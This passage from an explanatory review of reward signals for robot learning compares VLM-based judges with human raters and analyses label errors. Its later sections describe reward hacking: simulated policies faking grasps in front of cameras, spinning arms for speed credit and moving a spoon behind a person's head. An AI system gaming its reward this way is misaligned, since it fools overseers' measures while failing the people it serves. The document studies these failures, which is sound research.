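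Liang and colleagues used the same recordings to compare Robometer with RL-VLM-F, whose VLM compares still images. They ran RL-VLM-F with GPT-5 mini on the final frame of each attempt. When two attempts at one task differed in quality, RL-VLM-F picked the better one 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Robometer did so 82.5% of the time. When one of the videos showed the wrong task, the two methods were right 65.1% and 97.6% of the time, respectively. Each average covers six sets of 500 pairs, so chance can't explain the gaps. But RL-VLM-F may decline to choose, which presumably lowered its scores, and seeing only the final frame is a severe handicap. The result is better evidence about still images than about whether a general VLM could compare whole videos.

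### Robometer on real arms

In the most direct test, Liang and colleagues trained on a physical robot. They added a small network to steer $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy from Physical Intelligence, and trained that network on moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded, while a person only reset the scene. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes. With RoboReward 4B in place of Robometer, the success rate reached 55%.

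Each figure comes from 20 trials, so this gap alone could be luck, but the record of the training runs makes that less likely. In those runs, RoboReward correctly marked 6 attempts as successes and wrongly marked 45, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer marked 18 correctly and none wrongly. A false success in this setup both rewards the wrong behaviour and ends the attempt before the robot can do the right thing.

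On a two-part task, putting a toy corn cob in a pot and then putting the lid on, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid. These tests used RoboReward to detect the moment of success, but it was designed and trained to score finished attempts. The researchers also used the smaller of its two versions, though on their own recordings it ranked attempts slightly better than the larger one.

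None of these experiments included a run with human rewards, so they don't show how close Robometer comes to a person. In another experiment, which gives a partial answer, researchers trained a small SO-101 arm, a type absent from Robometer's training data, on a fixed set of successful and failed recordings. One alternative to Robometer rewarded only the known successes, at the end of each recording, as a laboratory could do with human success labels. Robometer's frame-by-frame scores gave on average 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. So even where people have marked which attempts worked, a progress score can help by showing which part of an attempt was useful.

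Robometer is also passable at detecting failures. On 100 attempts by a Franka arm, it caught 77% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the successes.

The model's scores depend on how the instruction is worded. On a long coffee-making task, scores stagnated or dipped with a brief instruction but rose steadily with a detailed one. Liang and colleagues also say that the model can't detect contact force or an unstable grip until the effects are visible, and that it wasn't trained to recognise dangerous situations. For example, a robot that squeezed a bag of crisps too hard would lose no reward until the bag visibly gave way.

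### Progress scores without any training

*TOPReward* does away with the reward model's training altogether. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show an ordinary VLM the video so far, with a statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. They ignore the written answer and read the probability that the VLM assigns to the word "True":

$$r_t = \ln P(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{instruction})$$

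If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.6, the reward rises from −4.6 to −2.3 and then −0.5. Using the probability avoids asking the VLM for a percentage, a task smaller open models do badly. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL's percentages had a correlation of only 0.32 with the order of the frames. TOPReward reached 0.94 with the same VLM, compared with 0.86 for Robometer.

Liang and colleagues also tested TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B and got almost the opposite result. On their own new recordings, TOPReward scored 0.40 and Robometer scored 0.94. Each team found that its own method did better on its own videos. One possible cause is the prompt format, since Chen and colleagues found that putting the question in the usual chat format can greatly reduce TOPReward's accuracy. Neither ranking is safe to rely on until someone outside both teams runs the two methods on the same videos.

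The measure is also weak because it checks only whether scores rise during a successful video. A model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect 1. In Liang and colleagues' simulator experiments, a version of their model trained only on progress labels nearly matched the full model on frame order (0.96 versus 0.98) but was much worse at ranking good and bad attempts (0.63 versus 0.92). Chen and colleagues also warn about this weakness, and add a test of whether the score drops when the instruction doesn't match the video.

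TOPReward can also improve imitation. Chen and colleagues trained a small arm on six tasks, giving more weight to the moments in a demonstration when the score rose. Success rose consistently, in one case from 7 to 10 out of 10, though a difference of that size could easily be luck. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses progress scores to weight imitation, on four real tasks with two types of robot. Unlike TOPReward, it first adapts the VLM by training separate add-ons to judge completion, estimate progress and compare frames.

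### What a robotics company does

Physical Intelligence still asks people whether each attempt worked. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot's reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end if the person marks the attempt as a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful attempt of $T$ steps, that total at step $t$ is

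$$V_t = -(T - t)$$

Dividing by $T$ gives $t/T - 1$, which is the elapsed-time score shifted down by one. The company's signal is therefore similar to the shortcut, but it improves on it in two ways. First, it divides by the length of the longest attempt at the task instead of the length of each video. If the longest attempt takes 400 steps, it starts at −1 and an attempt that takes 200 steps starts at −0.5, so the value function learns that some ways of starting are faster. Second, the value function also learns from failed attempts. If robots often drop a coffee filter after gripping it by the edge, that grip gets a low value even in an attempt that succeeds.

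The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action labelled positive if it improved the expected outcome by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. In use, the robot always receives the positive label. As in the method of Xia and colleagues, an expert sometimes takes over from the robot, and the expert's actions count as positive.

On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, the robots completed more than twice as many jobs per hour after this training and failed about half as often. One robot ran an espresso machine for 13 hours.

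Keeping the human label takes the company little time. An espresso attempt can take up to 200 seconds and a box up to 600, so a two-second answer adds about 1% or less. The label also lets the company include requirements other than speed. Spilling the coffee counts as a failure, and in one experiment so did folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. Apart from that label, the reward measures only speed, so a robot loses no points for handling the cup roughly if it spills nothing, but loses a point for every extra step it takes to be careful.

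## How often do automatic judges agree with people?

Physical Intelligence still asks people whether each attempt worked, but most cheaper signals use an automatic judge instead, on the assumption that it would give the same answer. In 2026, several teams tested this by having people and VLMs judge the same robot videos. In the best results, the VLMs agreed with people on about 80% to 90% of pairs, close to how often people agree with each other. But much of that agreement could come from recognising how far the robot got, and VLMs seem much less reliable at judging how well it did the task.

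### Measuring agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of rollout pairs for which the judge picks the rollout that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50% if the judge must choose one of the two, and 33% if it can also call a tie.

Rank correlation suits judges that score rollouts one at a time. The judge's scores put the rollouts in one order and people's scores put them in another. Spearman's version compares the positions:

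$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts and $d$ is the difference between a rollout's positions in the two orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two orders of six rollouts differ only in that two neighbours are swapped, $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.94.

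Middling correlations are weaker than they sound. If the scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin\left(2 \sin \frac{\pi \rho}{6}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.3 then means 60% of pairs, 0.5 means 67% and 0.8 means 80%.

Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common. If 90% of rollouts fail, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people 90% of the time without watching anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

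$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. The judge that always answers "failure" gets a kappa of 0.

*R^3* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason in words, compares GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements with those of three people on 100 written answers from the paper's own model. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of the three people 93% of the time (kappa 0.88), and the individual people agreed with that majority 94.7% of the time (kappa 0.91).

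### How often people agree with each other

If two people watch the same pair of rollouts and choose differently, an automatic judge can match only one of them. How often people agree with each other therefore limits how often we can expect a judge to agree with them.

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, measured this with three people who each compared 200 pairs of simulated rollouts in two settings. All three made the same choice on 78.5% of pairs from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and on 80% of pairs from a simulator that the team had matched to its own robot. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairings of people still agrees. So on LIBERO, two people picked at random agree on

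$$0.785 + \frac{0.215}{3} \approx 86\%$$

of pairs, and in the matched simulator on 87%.

Wang and colleagues gave the VLMs a slightly easier test by comparing them with the majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes. On average, the three people each agreed with the majority about 93% of the time, but that figure is inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. A fourth person would probably agree with the majority between 86% and 93% of the time, which is the fairest standard for a VLM.

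Agreement between people depends on the question and the length of the video. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two people annotated each of 914 clips from world models, which are AI models that generate video of what a robot might do. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure and 0.66 on the type of failure. Agreement on whether there was a failure fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds.

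*SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety checks with human labels on 240 simulated rollouts. The checks caught 99% of the rollouts that people called unsafe, and people agreed with 96% of the warnings. But the paper treats the human labels as a visual check rather than an error-free reference, because people can miss a brief contact in a video.

### Testing the judges

R2S-Eval tested eight open VLMs. Each VLM first described each video under four headings: smoothness, continuity, task success and visible control of force. It then read the two descriptions and picked the better rollout, with no ties allowed. The human judges used the same four criteria.

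On LIBERO, the VLMs agreed with the majority on 82.9% of pairs on average, and the best VLM on 87%. In the matched simulator, the paper reports an average of 91.9%, although its eight individual results average 90.9%. So the typical VLM did slightly worse than a fourth person on LIBERO and about as well as one in the matched simulator. The difference may arise because the policies in the matched simulator varied more in ability. Three succeeded in more than half of their attempts and the other three in about 5% or fewer, which should make many comparisons easy.

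*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM on the RoboReward videos both to score rollouts and to compare them. On 1,000 test cases, its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42. The RoboReward model of the same size reached 0.49 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores. All the models tested agreed with people more when comparing rollouts than when scoring them.

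On a larger test set, the new model gave the same answer as people for 83% of pairs of robot videos, with ties allowed. This figure cannot be compared directly with the correlation of 0.55, because the two measure different things. The correlation uses finer human ratings, and its 1,000 cases probably include some in which the model judged written answers about a video instead of the robot's behaviour.

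An automatic judge's scores can also conflict with its own direct comparisons. When GPT-5 mini produced the training labels for TrustRoboReward, the rollout with the lower score won the direct comparison in about 20% of pairs. Because the comparisons matched human judgements better, the researchers adjusted the scores to fit the comparisons. If two rollouts score 3 and 2 but the comparison favours the one with 2, both get the average of 2.5, rounded up to 3.

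In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model (VLM) as a judge of generated robot video. They used 50 videos that people had scored on six qualities, including whether the robot followed the instruction and whether its contact with objects looked natural. Half were real recordings that the researchers had degraded, for example by blurring or shuffling the frames, and half came from video-generating models.

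Fifty videos form 1,225 pairs. A VLM that the team had fine-tuned for the job ordered 87.6% of the pairs the same way people did. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 73.8%, and four open VLMs without fine-tuning agreed on 53% to 62%. The team's VLM was based on one of those four, and fine-tuning raised its agreement with people by 25 percentage points.

The fine-tuned judge had an advantage because it had trained on 10,000 videos that included the same kinds of spoiled and generated clips. The 1,225 pairs also came from only 50 videos, so misjudging one video affects 49 pairs. Some clips were spoiled by shuffling their frames, a fault that footage of a real robot wouldn't normally have. The result shows that training on scored examples can greatly improve agreement, but it is weak evidence of how well this judge would assess a physical robot.

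### Whether the robot did the task, and how

Most of this evidence combines agreement about whether the robot succeeded with agreement about how well it did the task. People usually prefer a successful rollout to a failed one, so a judge that only recognises success will usually agree with them when one rollout succeeds and the other fails. But it can't tell which rollout is better when both succeed and one is gentler.

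The overall agreement rate on LIBERO doesn't establish that VLMs can reliably choose the better of two successes. Of the 200 pairs, 67 contained a success and a failure, 67 contained two failures and 66 contained two successes. An agreement rate of 82.9% is about 166 pairs. If the VLMs agreed with people on all 134 pairs that included a failure, they would have had to agree on only 32 of the 66 pairs with two successes to reach that rate, which is no better than guessing. The same calculation for the matched simulator gives at least 48 of the 66, or about 73%. These are minimums, and the VLMs probably did better on pairs of successes and worse on the others. In one of the paper's examples, a VLM correctly prefers a smooth grasp to one that needed a second try.

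*TrustRoboReward* mostly evaluates whether the robot did the task. Its scores cover only the final state, and its comparisons consider smoothness and side effects only when rollouts end in similar states. RoboReward's benchmark errors have the same limitation.

*Eval-Actions* (2026) compared several kinds of label with experts' grades for how well a robot carried out a task. *Shades of Success* (2026) compared automatic scores with people's average quality ratings for 105 rollouts, 81 of which succeeded.

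| Compared with human ratings of quality | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| *Eval-Actions*: success or failure | 0.53 |
| *Eval-Actions*: formula using physical measurements | 0.78 |
| *Eval-Actions*: one expert against the others | 0.91 |
| *Shades of Success*: Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.28 |
| *Shades of Success*: score based on learned progress | 0.50 |
| *Shades of Success*: index based on constraints on the objects | 0.81 |

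The experts largely agreed about quality, so differences in taste alone don't explain the low figures. Even a perfect success detector would reach only 0.53 on the *Eval-Actions* data.

Qwen3-VL-32B's correlation of 0.28 in *Shades of Success* corresponds to ordering only about 59% of pairs correctly, yet the same model agreed with people on 87% and 92% of pairs in R2S-Eval. *Shades of Success* gave the model the same quality criteria as the human raters but had it score one video at a time, whereas R2S-Eval had it compare two descriptions. The share of failures also differed. About three quarters of the rollouts in *Shades of Success* were successes, while two thirds of the pairs in R2S-Eval included a failure. Both differences should make R2S-Eval easier, though nobody has tested how much each one matters.

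Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, found a similar gap on about 2,300 recordings from 15 types of robot. The VLMs they tested were good at recognising success but struggled with other aspects of quality. The team also built a 0-to-5 score that combines several aspects. It matched people's choices in 80% of pairs, about as often as people matched each other.

In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) asked VLMs to pick the robot path that matched a stated wish, such as staying away from a lamp or moving in a zigzag. Every path reached the goal, so the choice did not depend on success. The researchers showed the paths as coloured dots on a picture of a simulated home, and determined the right answer from a description they had written for each path.

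On 126 problems in which the robot moved through a room, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right path 71.4% of the time. It did better on preferences about distance (74.4%) than on preferences about style (63.9%). On 432 problems with a robot arm, its accuracy was 65.5%. It often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, which an ordinary path planner can calculate. Vision-language models also sometimes chose a colour that wasn't in the picture.

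The two leading models in the test, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, are now old, so newer models may well do better. Accuracy was highest when all the paths appeared in one picture and lower when the VLM scored each path separately, which again favours comparison. But the dots show only the shape of a path, not the robot's speed or grip.

### Hand-written rewards face the same test

Hand-written reward formulas can also disagree with people, as VLMs do. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement for a formula they had written to teach a small drone to fly loops. The formula rewarded speed along a circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane or giving abrupt commands. One person compared 1,000 pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long. The table leaves out 76 ties.

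| | Person preferred clip 1 | Person preferred clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula preferred clip 1 | 323 | 167 |
| Formula preferred clip 2 | 196 | 238 |

The person and the formula agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Chance would give 50.4%, so kappa is only 0.21. The person had designed the formula, so they knew what it was for. Merk and colleagues suggest that people respond to smoothness, timing and the overall look of a manoeuvre, which are hard to express as a reward for each moment.

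Some of the disagreement may have other causes. Nobody judged the same pairs twice, so we can't tell how consistent the person was. The system also chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and these were probably harder than average. The 60.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the VLMs' results. Still, policies trained on the formula and policies trained on the person's answers both flew loops on a real drone, so a reward can disagree with a person on many short clips and still teach the basic manoeuvre.

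### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, and its mistakes are random and independent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a perfect label carries one bit of information and the judge's label carries $1 - H(e)$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy formula used for choosing questions. It therefore takes at least $1/(1 - H(e))$ of the judge's labels to match the information in one perfect label.

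| Labels that are wrong | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 39.3% (the drone formula's rate) | 0.03 | 30 |

If 30% of the labels are wrong instead of 20%, more than twice as many are needed. In practice, both error rates would require more labels than calculated, because the calculation is for a learning algorithm that extracts every bit of information from them.

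Needing 3.6 times as many labels hardly matters with a large store of recordings, since the automatic judge can easily label the extra pairs. It matters much more if each label needs new rollouts. Using the invented times from earlier, an operator beside the robot spends 130 seconds on each comparison, including 10 seconds to decide. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time saves those 10 seconds but needs 3.6 comparisons for each of the operator's, which takes about 430 seconds of the operator's time. If the operator is also wrong 10% of the time, the fair ratio is 0.53 to 0.28, so the judge needs 1.9 comparisons for each of the operator's. That takes about 230 seconds, still much longer than the 130 seconds needed when the operator decides.

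### Why more labels don't fix a bias

Those calculations work because random errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer rollout A with probability $p$, and the judge flips their answer with probability $e$. Over many labels, A wins with probability

$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

If $e$ is below 0.5, this is above 0.5 whenever $p$ is. The errors make the preference look weaker than it is but don't reverse it, so with enough labels we can still tell which rollout people prefer.

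Now suppose a judge never detects whether the gripper is inside a cup. Reaching inside is slightly faster, so the judge always picks it, while people prefer the handle. If one pair in five depends on this difference and the judge is right about the rest, its pairwise accuracy is 80%, the same as a judge that errs at random 20% of the time. But 1,000 labels contain 200 votes for putting the gripper in the cup and none against it. With 100,000 labels there are 20,000 such votes, so adding labels makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

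For an estimate based on $n$ labels, the average squared error is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

More labels shrink only the second part.

Some biases are easy to turn into random errors. In R2S-Eval, the VLMs tended to favour the first video when two were nearly equal, though their choice stayed the same in 91.5% of cases when the order was reversed. R2S-Eval randomised the positions, so this bias favoured neither policy in the long run. No similar fix works for the cup, because the judge's mistake depends on what the robot did.

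Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If every VLM sees the same video from an angle that hides the inside of the cup, they may all agree on the wrong answer. Making the labels more consistent doesn't help either. The *TrustRoboReward* paper warns that if its comparison labels are biased, editing the scores to fit them keeps the bias and can spread it to the scores.

Overall agreement therefore can't show how harmful a judge's errors are. It is more useful to check whether the judge keeps favouring the same kind of behaviour in the pairs where it disagrees with people.

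### Whose judgement should the judge reproduce?

In R2S-Eval, the three people split two to one on about a fifth of the pairs, and the paper counted the majority's choice as correct. This makes sense if the third person overlooked something, but not if they had different preferences.

Suppose seven people out of ten always prefer a faster robot and three always prefer a gentler one. A reward model trained on all their answers learns that the faster rollout wins 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of

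$$\ln \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

or a mild preference for speed, although nobody in the group has a mild preference. A judge that copies the majority would agree with 70% of the answers but would be wrong every time for the three people who want a gentler robot. Asking more people would measure the split more precisely without resolving it.

If the robot works for one person and the question is about taste, the judge should match that person's judgement, and its agreement with a panel of strangers is weak evidence that it does. One alternative is for the person to state what they want and the VLM to pick only the behaviour that fits, as in the path-selection test. The VLM then doesn't have to guess what people want, but it still has to recognise which behaviour fits, and Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong path in roughly three cases out of ten.

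The user's preference shouldn't be the only reference. For factual questions, such as whether the gripper touched a hot pan, a sensor may be a better reference than anyone watching a video. If the robot carries a knife past someone else, that person's view matters too, even if the user is happy with how close the knife gets.

Even one person can hold two conflicting standards. The drone's designer wrote a formula that penalised abrupt commands, then often preferred clips that the formula scored lower. Their choices may have been a better guide to what they wanted than the formula was. But Merk and colleagues point out that viewers can't see some properties of a flight, such as how much energy it uses. A judge trained to copy the person's choices would not account for those properties, even if the person would have cared about them.

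People agree more often when they judge by written criteria, partly because what counts is fixed in advance. The R2S-Eval criteria cover smoothness, continuity, completion and force. They leave out hygiene, which was among the most common criteria annotators named when Torne and colleagues let them choose their own for plating toast. People and VLMs could therefore agree on every pair under the four R2S-Eval criteria and still prefer a robot that picks up the toast with a dirty gripper.

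## What happens when a robot is trained hard on a cheap signal?

Agreement rates usually describe rollouts that did not come from a policy trained to score well with that judge. Training changes which rollouts the judge scores, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether the high score reflects good performance or a mistake by the judge.

Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt. It can earn that reward by cleaning the floor or by driving up to a wall so that the camera shows only the wall. Researchers call the second behaviour reward hacking, or reward exploitation. To learn it, the robot only has to try it once by accident, score well and repeat it, without any intention to deceive.

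### How a 5% error can take over

Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a cup. At the start, 70% of its rollouts fail and 25% succeed. In the other 5%, the gripper closes in front of the cup and looks on video as if it is holding it. An automatic judge gives 0.1 to failures, 0.8 to real grasps and 0.9 to fake ones. The fake grasps score highest because the gripper hides any sign of a loose hold. The judge is wrong only about the fake grasps, so it is right on 95% of rollouts.

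Now suppose that training takes $n$ attempts, keeps the one with the highest score and teaches the policy to copy it. A larger $n$ stands for harder training. The kept attempt is a real grasp if none of the $n$ attempts is fake and at least one works:

$$P(\text{real grasp}) = 0.95^n - 0.70^n$$

| Attempts per kept rollout | Real grasps | Fake grasps | Judge's average score | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
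| 1 | 25% | 5% | 0.32 | 95% |
| 6 | 62% | 26% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% | 0.86 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | 0.89 | 8% |

Gentle selection more than doubles the robot's success rate, which peaks at six attempts. With more attempts, the robot gets worse while its score keeps rising, so anyone watching only the score would think training was going well. The judge is the same throughout, but the share of rollouts it judges correctly falls from 95% to 8%.

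The numbers are invented, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found the same rise and fall in a wide range of environments and reward functions. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or algorithms start to optimise it.

The fake grasp fools the judge every time, so the policy can learn it. Random errors would do less harm, because they would give the policy no consistent behaviour to learn.

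A more accurate judge only delays the problem if the same kind of error remains. If fake grasps made up 0.1% of the first rollouts, the judge would be 99.9% accurate, and it would take about 700 attempts instead of 14 before the kept rollout was more likely to be fake than not. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any error rate an engineer accepts, there are sets of data on which a reward model can be that accurate and still produce a bad policy. This can happen because behaviour that is rare in the test data hardly affects the average error, but training can make that behaviour common.

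### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn grasping from people's choices between clips. It instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the evaluators' viewpoint.

A picture from one camera doesn't directly show how far away things are, so a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it, and the evaluators weren't careless to confuse the two. They preferred the clips that looked like grasping, the reward model learned to reward that appearance, and the policy learned an easy way to produce it. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth. The announcement doesn't report how many answers had favoured the fake grasp before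 somebody noticed.

So replacing an automatic judge with a person doesn't remove the risk if the person watches the same video. An operator standing beside a real robot, or a remote judge with a second camera at the side, would probably have seen the gap between hand and object immediately.

### 97% accuracy and a spoon behind the head

A reward model can also go wrong when every label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) on three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a small arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took an expert policy and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 rollouts of widely varying quality. A script compared every pair using the true reward, which gave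 52,326 labels.

The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and tested it on pairs from 60 other rollouts. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
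| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures come from errors in the learned reward, not from weak training of the policies. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the policy that reached the target. The learning algorithm had found behavior that the reward model scored highly, but it was the wrong behavior.

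The cause is causal confusion, where the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make it good. In the reaching data, the arm happened to move slightly faster in better rollouts, so the reward model gave a little credit for speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any training rollout, and the small credit added up to a high score.

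The feeding robot's mistake is easier to see in a formula. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, $-|d|$. Almost all the training rollouts approached from the front, where

$$-|d| = d \quad \text{when } d \le 0$$

A reward model that learns $d$ instead of $-|d|$ therefore makes no mistakes on those rollouts. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true score is −10 and the learned score is +10. The policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant measurements from the model's input didn't help, because the model had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant feature and the score. On the reaching task, where the main problem was irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds, removing them greatly improved the policy.

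More labels raised success at feeding from 6% with 780 labels to 60% with 52,326, but hardly helped with scratching. Tien and colleagues found that when about 3% of the labels were wrong, adding more could even make the policy worse. Random errors cancel out when the question is which of two rollouts people prefer, but the reward model must also extrapolate to behaviour nobody has labelled.

Missing information did even more damage. When the feeding robot's reward model couldn't detect the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that couldn't detect the food still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the policy's own inputs don't explain the failure. A judge that watches a real robot through one camera may also miss information it needs.

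These reward models received exact positions and speeds, and a simulated robot could practise for a million steps. A physical robot that starts with a competent policy and trains for 40 minutes has less opportunity to find strange behaviour. The problem also doesn't occur in every task. On a simulated running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed, the learned reward was roughly right once it had several thousand labels.

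Lee and colleagues, however, found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on new rollouts and the final success rate of the policy trained with it. They trained the policies in simulation, starting each one from demonstrations, and their reward models ranged from an unadapted VLM to fully trained ones. Accuracy is probably a good way to tell bad reward models from decent ones, especially when the policy stays close to familiar behaviour. It is much less useful for choosing between two reward models that are both above 95%. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

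### Adding a reason to each choice

A choice between two rollouts doesn't by itself show which difference mattered. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. Either size or colour could explain every choice. If the person adds "because the box is larger", that rules out colour.

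Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each rollout into a list of numbers $\phi$, the task description into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$. The reward is the product $\phi \cdot \theta$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

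ReCouPLe also splits the reward into two parts, one for the stated reason and one for everything else. Suppose the reason is size, and the large red box scores 2 for size and 3 for the rest, while the small blue box scores 1 and 0. The total gap of 4 would be enough for ordinary training, but only 1 of it comes from size. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the size part alone, so that gap has to grow, and penalises the gap of 3 in the rest to shrink it towards zero. A looser version only requires the gap in size to be larger than the gap in the rest.

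The researchers tested this in simulation, where the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours. The table gives the average accuracy of reward models that judged from images.

| Training | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Each task alone, choices only | 95.3% | 32.3% |
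| Four tasks together, choices only | 96.4% | 70.5% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra training target | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe | 99.3% | 98.5% |

All four models score well on familiar colours. When the colours are swapped, the models trained on one task at a time do worse than guessing, because colour now indicates the wrong cube. More than half of the improvement comes from training on tasks in which colour indicated different answers, and this training doesn't require any reasons. A laboratory could get some of that benefit by varying the objects, lighting and background between rollouts.

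People wouldn't have to explain every choice. In a test on picking up the larger cube, which used exact positions instead of images, accuracy after the swap was 82% when every label had a reason and 78% when a quarter did. It was 60% after training on the same two tasks without reasons.

A script generated both the preferences and the reasons, and on the cube tasks the reasons always named the right feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect, and they didn't test the method on a physical robot. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often, but they learned from a fixed set of recordings and couldn't search for new ways to score well. A reason can also fail to show which reward is correct. "Because the spoon is closer to the mouth" fits both $d$ and $-|d|$ if every spoon in the data is in front of the face.

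### False successes on real robots

The bowl-moving experiment by Liang and colleagues provides the clearest recent figures from hardware. RoboReward 4B marked 51 attempts as successful, but 45 of them were failures, often involving the wrong object. The robot still improved, so the errors hindered its learning but did not completely determine what it learned.

This doesn't quite prove that the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The starting policy may have often reached for the wrong object, and the reward model failed to correct it. The evidence for exploitation would be stronger if the share of false successes grew during training. Either way, the robot learns less than it would from accurate labels, as happened with the automatic rewards in Lee and colleagues' trial.

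Robometer never labelled a failure as a success in the bowl experiment, but its reliability varies by task. Liang and colleagues measured how well it detected failures on seven tasks, using a score that reaches 1 only if the model detects every failure and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.94 on moving a banana and 0.58 on folding a towel. The average was 0.81, which overstates how reliable it would be for training a robot to fold towels.

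### Keeping the policy where the judge is reliable

The worst errors tend to involve unfamiliar behaviour, so an obvious defence is to limit how far the policy moves from familiar behaviour. The constant β in DPO holds the policy near its starting point, while Bai and colleagues keep theirs close to behaviour that scores well under a more cautious estimate.

Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise behaviour that differed from the reward model's training data, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for such behaviour. They tried four penalty strengths. None helped, and performance got even worse, because the second network was also learned and had its own errors that the policy could exploit. They had also stopped updating this network before the policy began training.

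REBEL adds the restraint to the reward model instead. When fitting the human labels, it also takes into account how much reward the model predicts for the current policy. In the later version of the paper, the reward model maximises

$$\text{fit to the labels} - \lambda \times \text{predicted reward of the current policy}$$

where λ sets the strength of the second term. With this minus sign, the model can't give the policy's behaviour high scores unless they help explain people's answers, which makes sense as a defence. But Chakraborty and colleagues used a plus sign in the first version, and both versions explain the term in words as raising the current policy's reward. That would favour whatever the policy already does, including any trick it has found. The paper therefore leaves it unclear why the method works.

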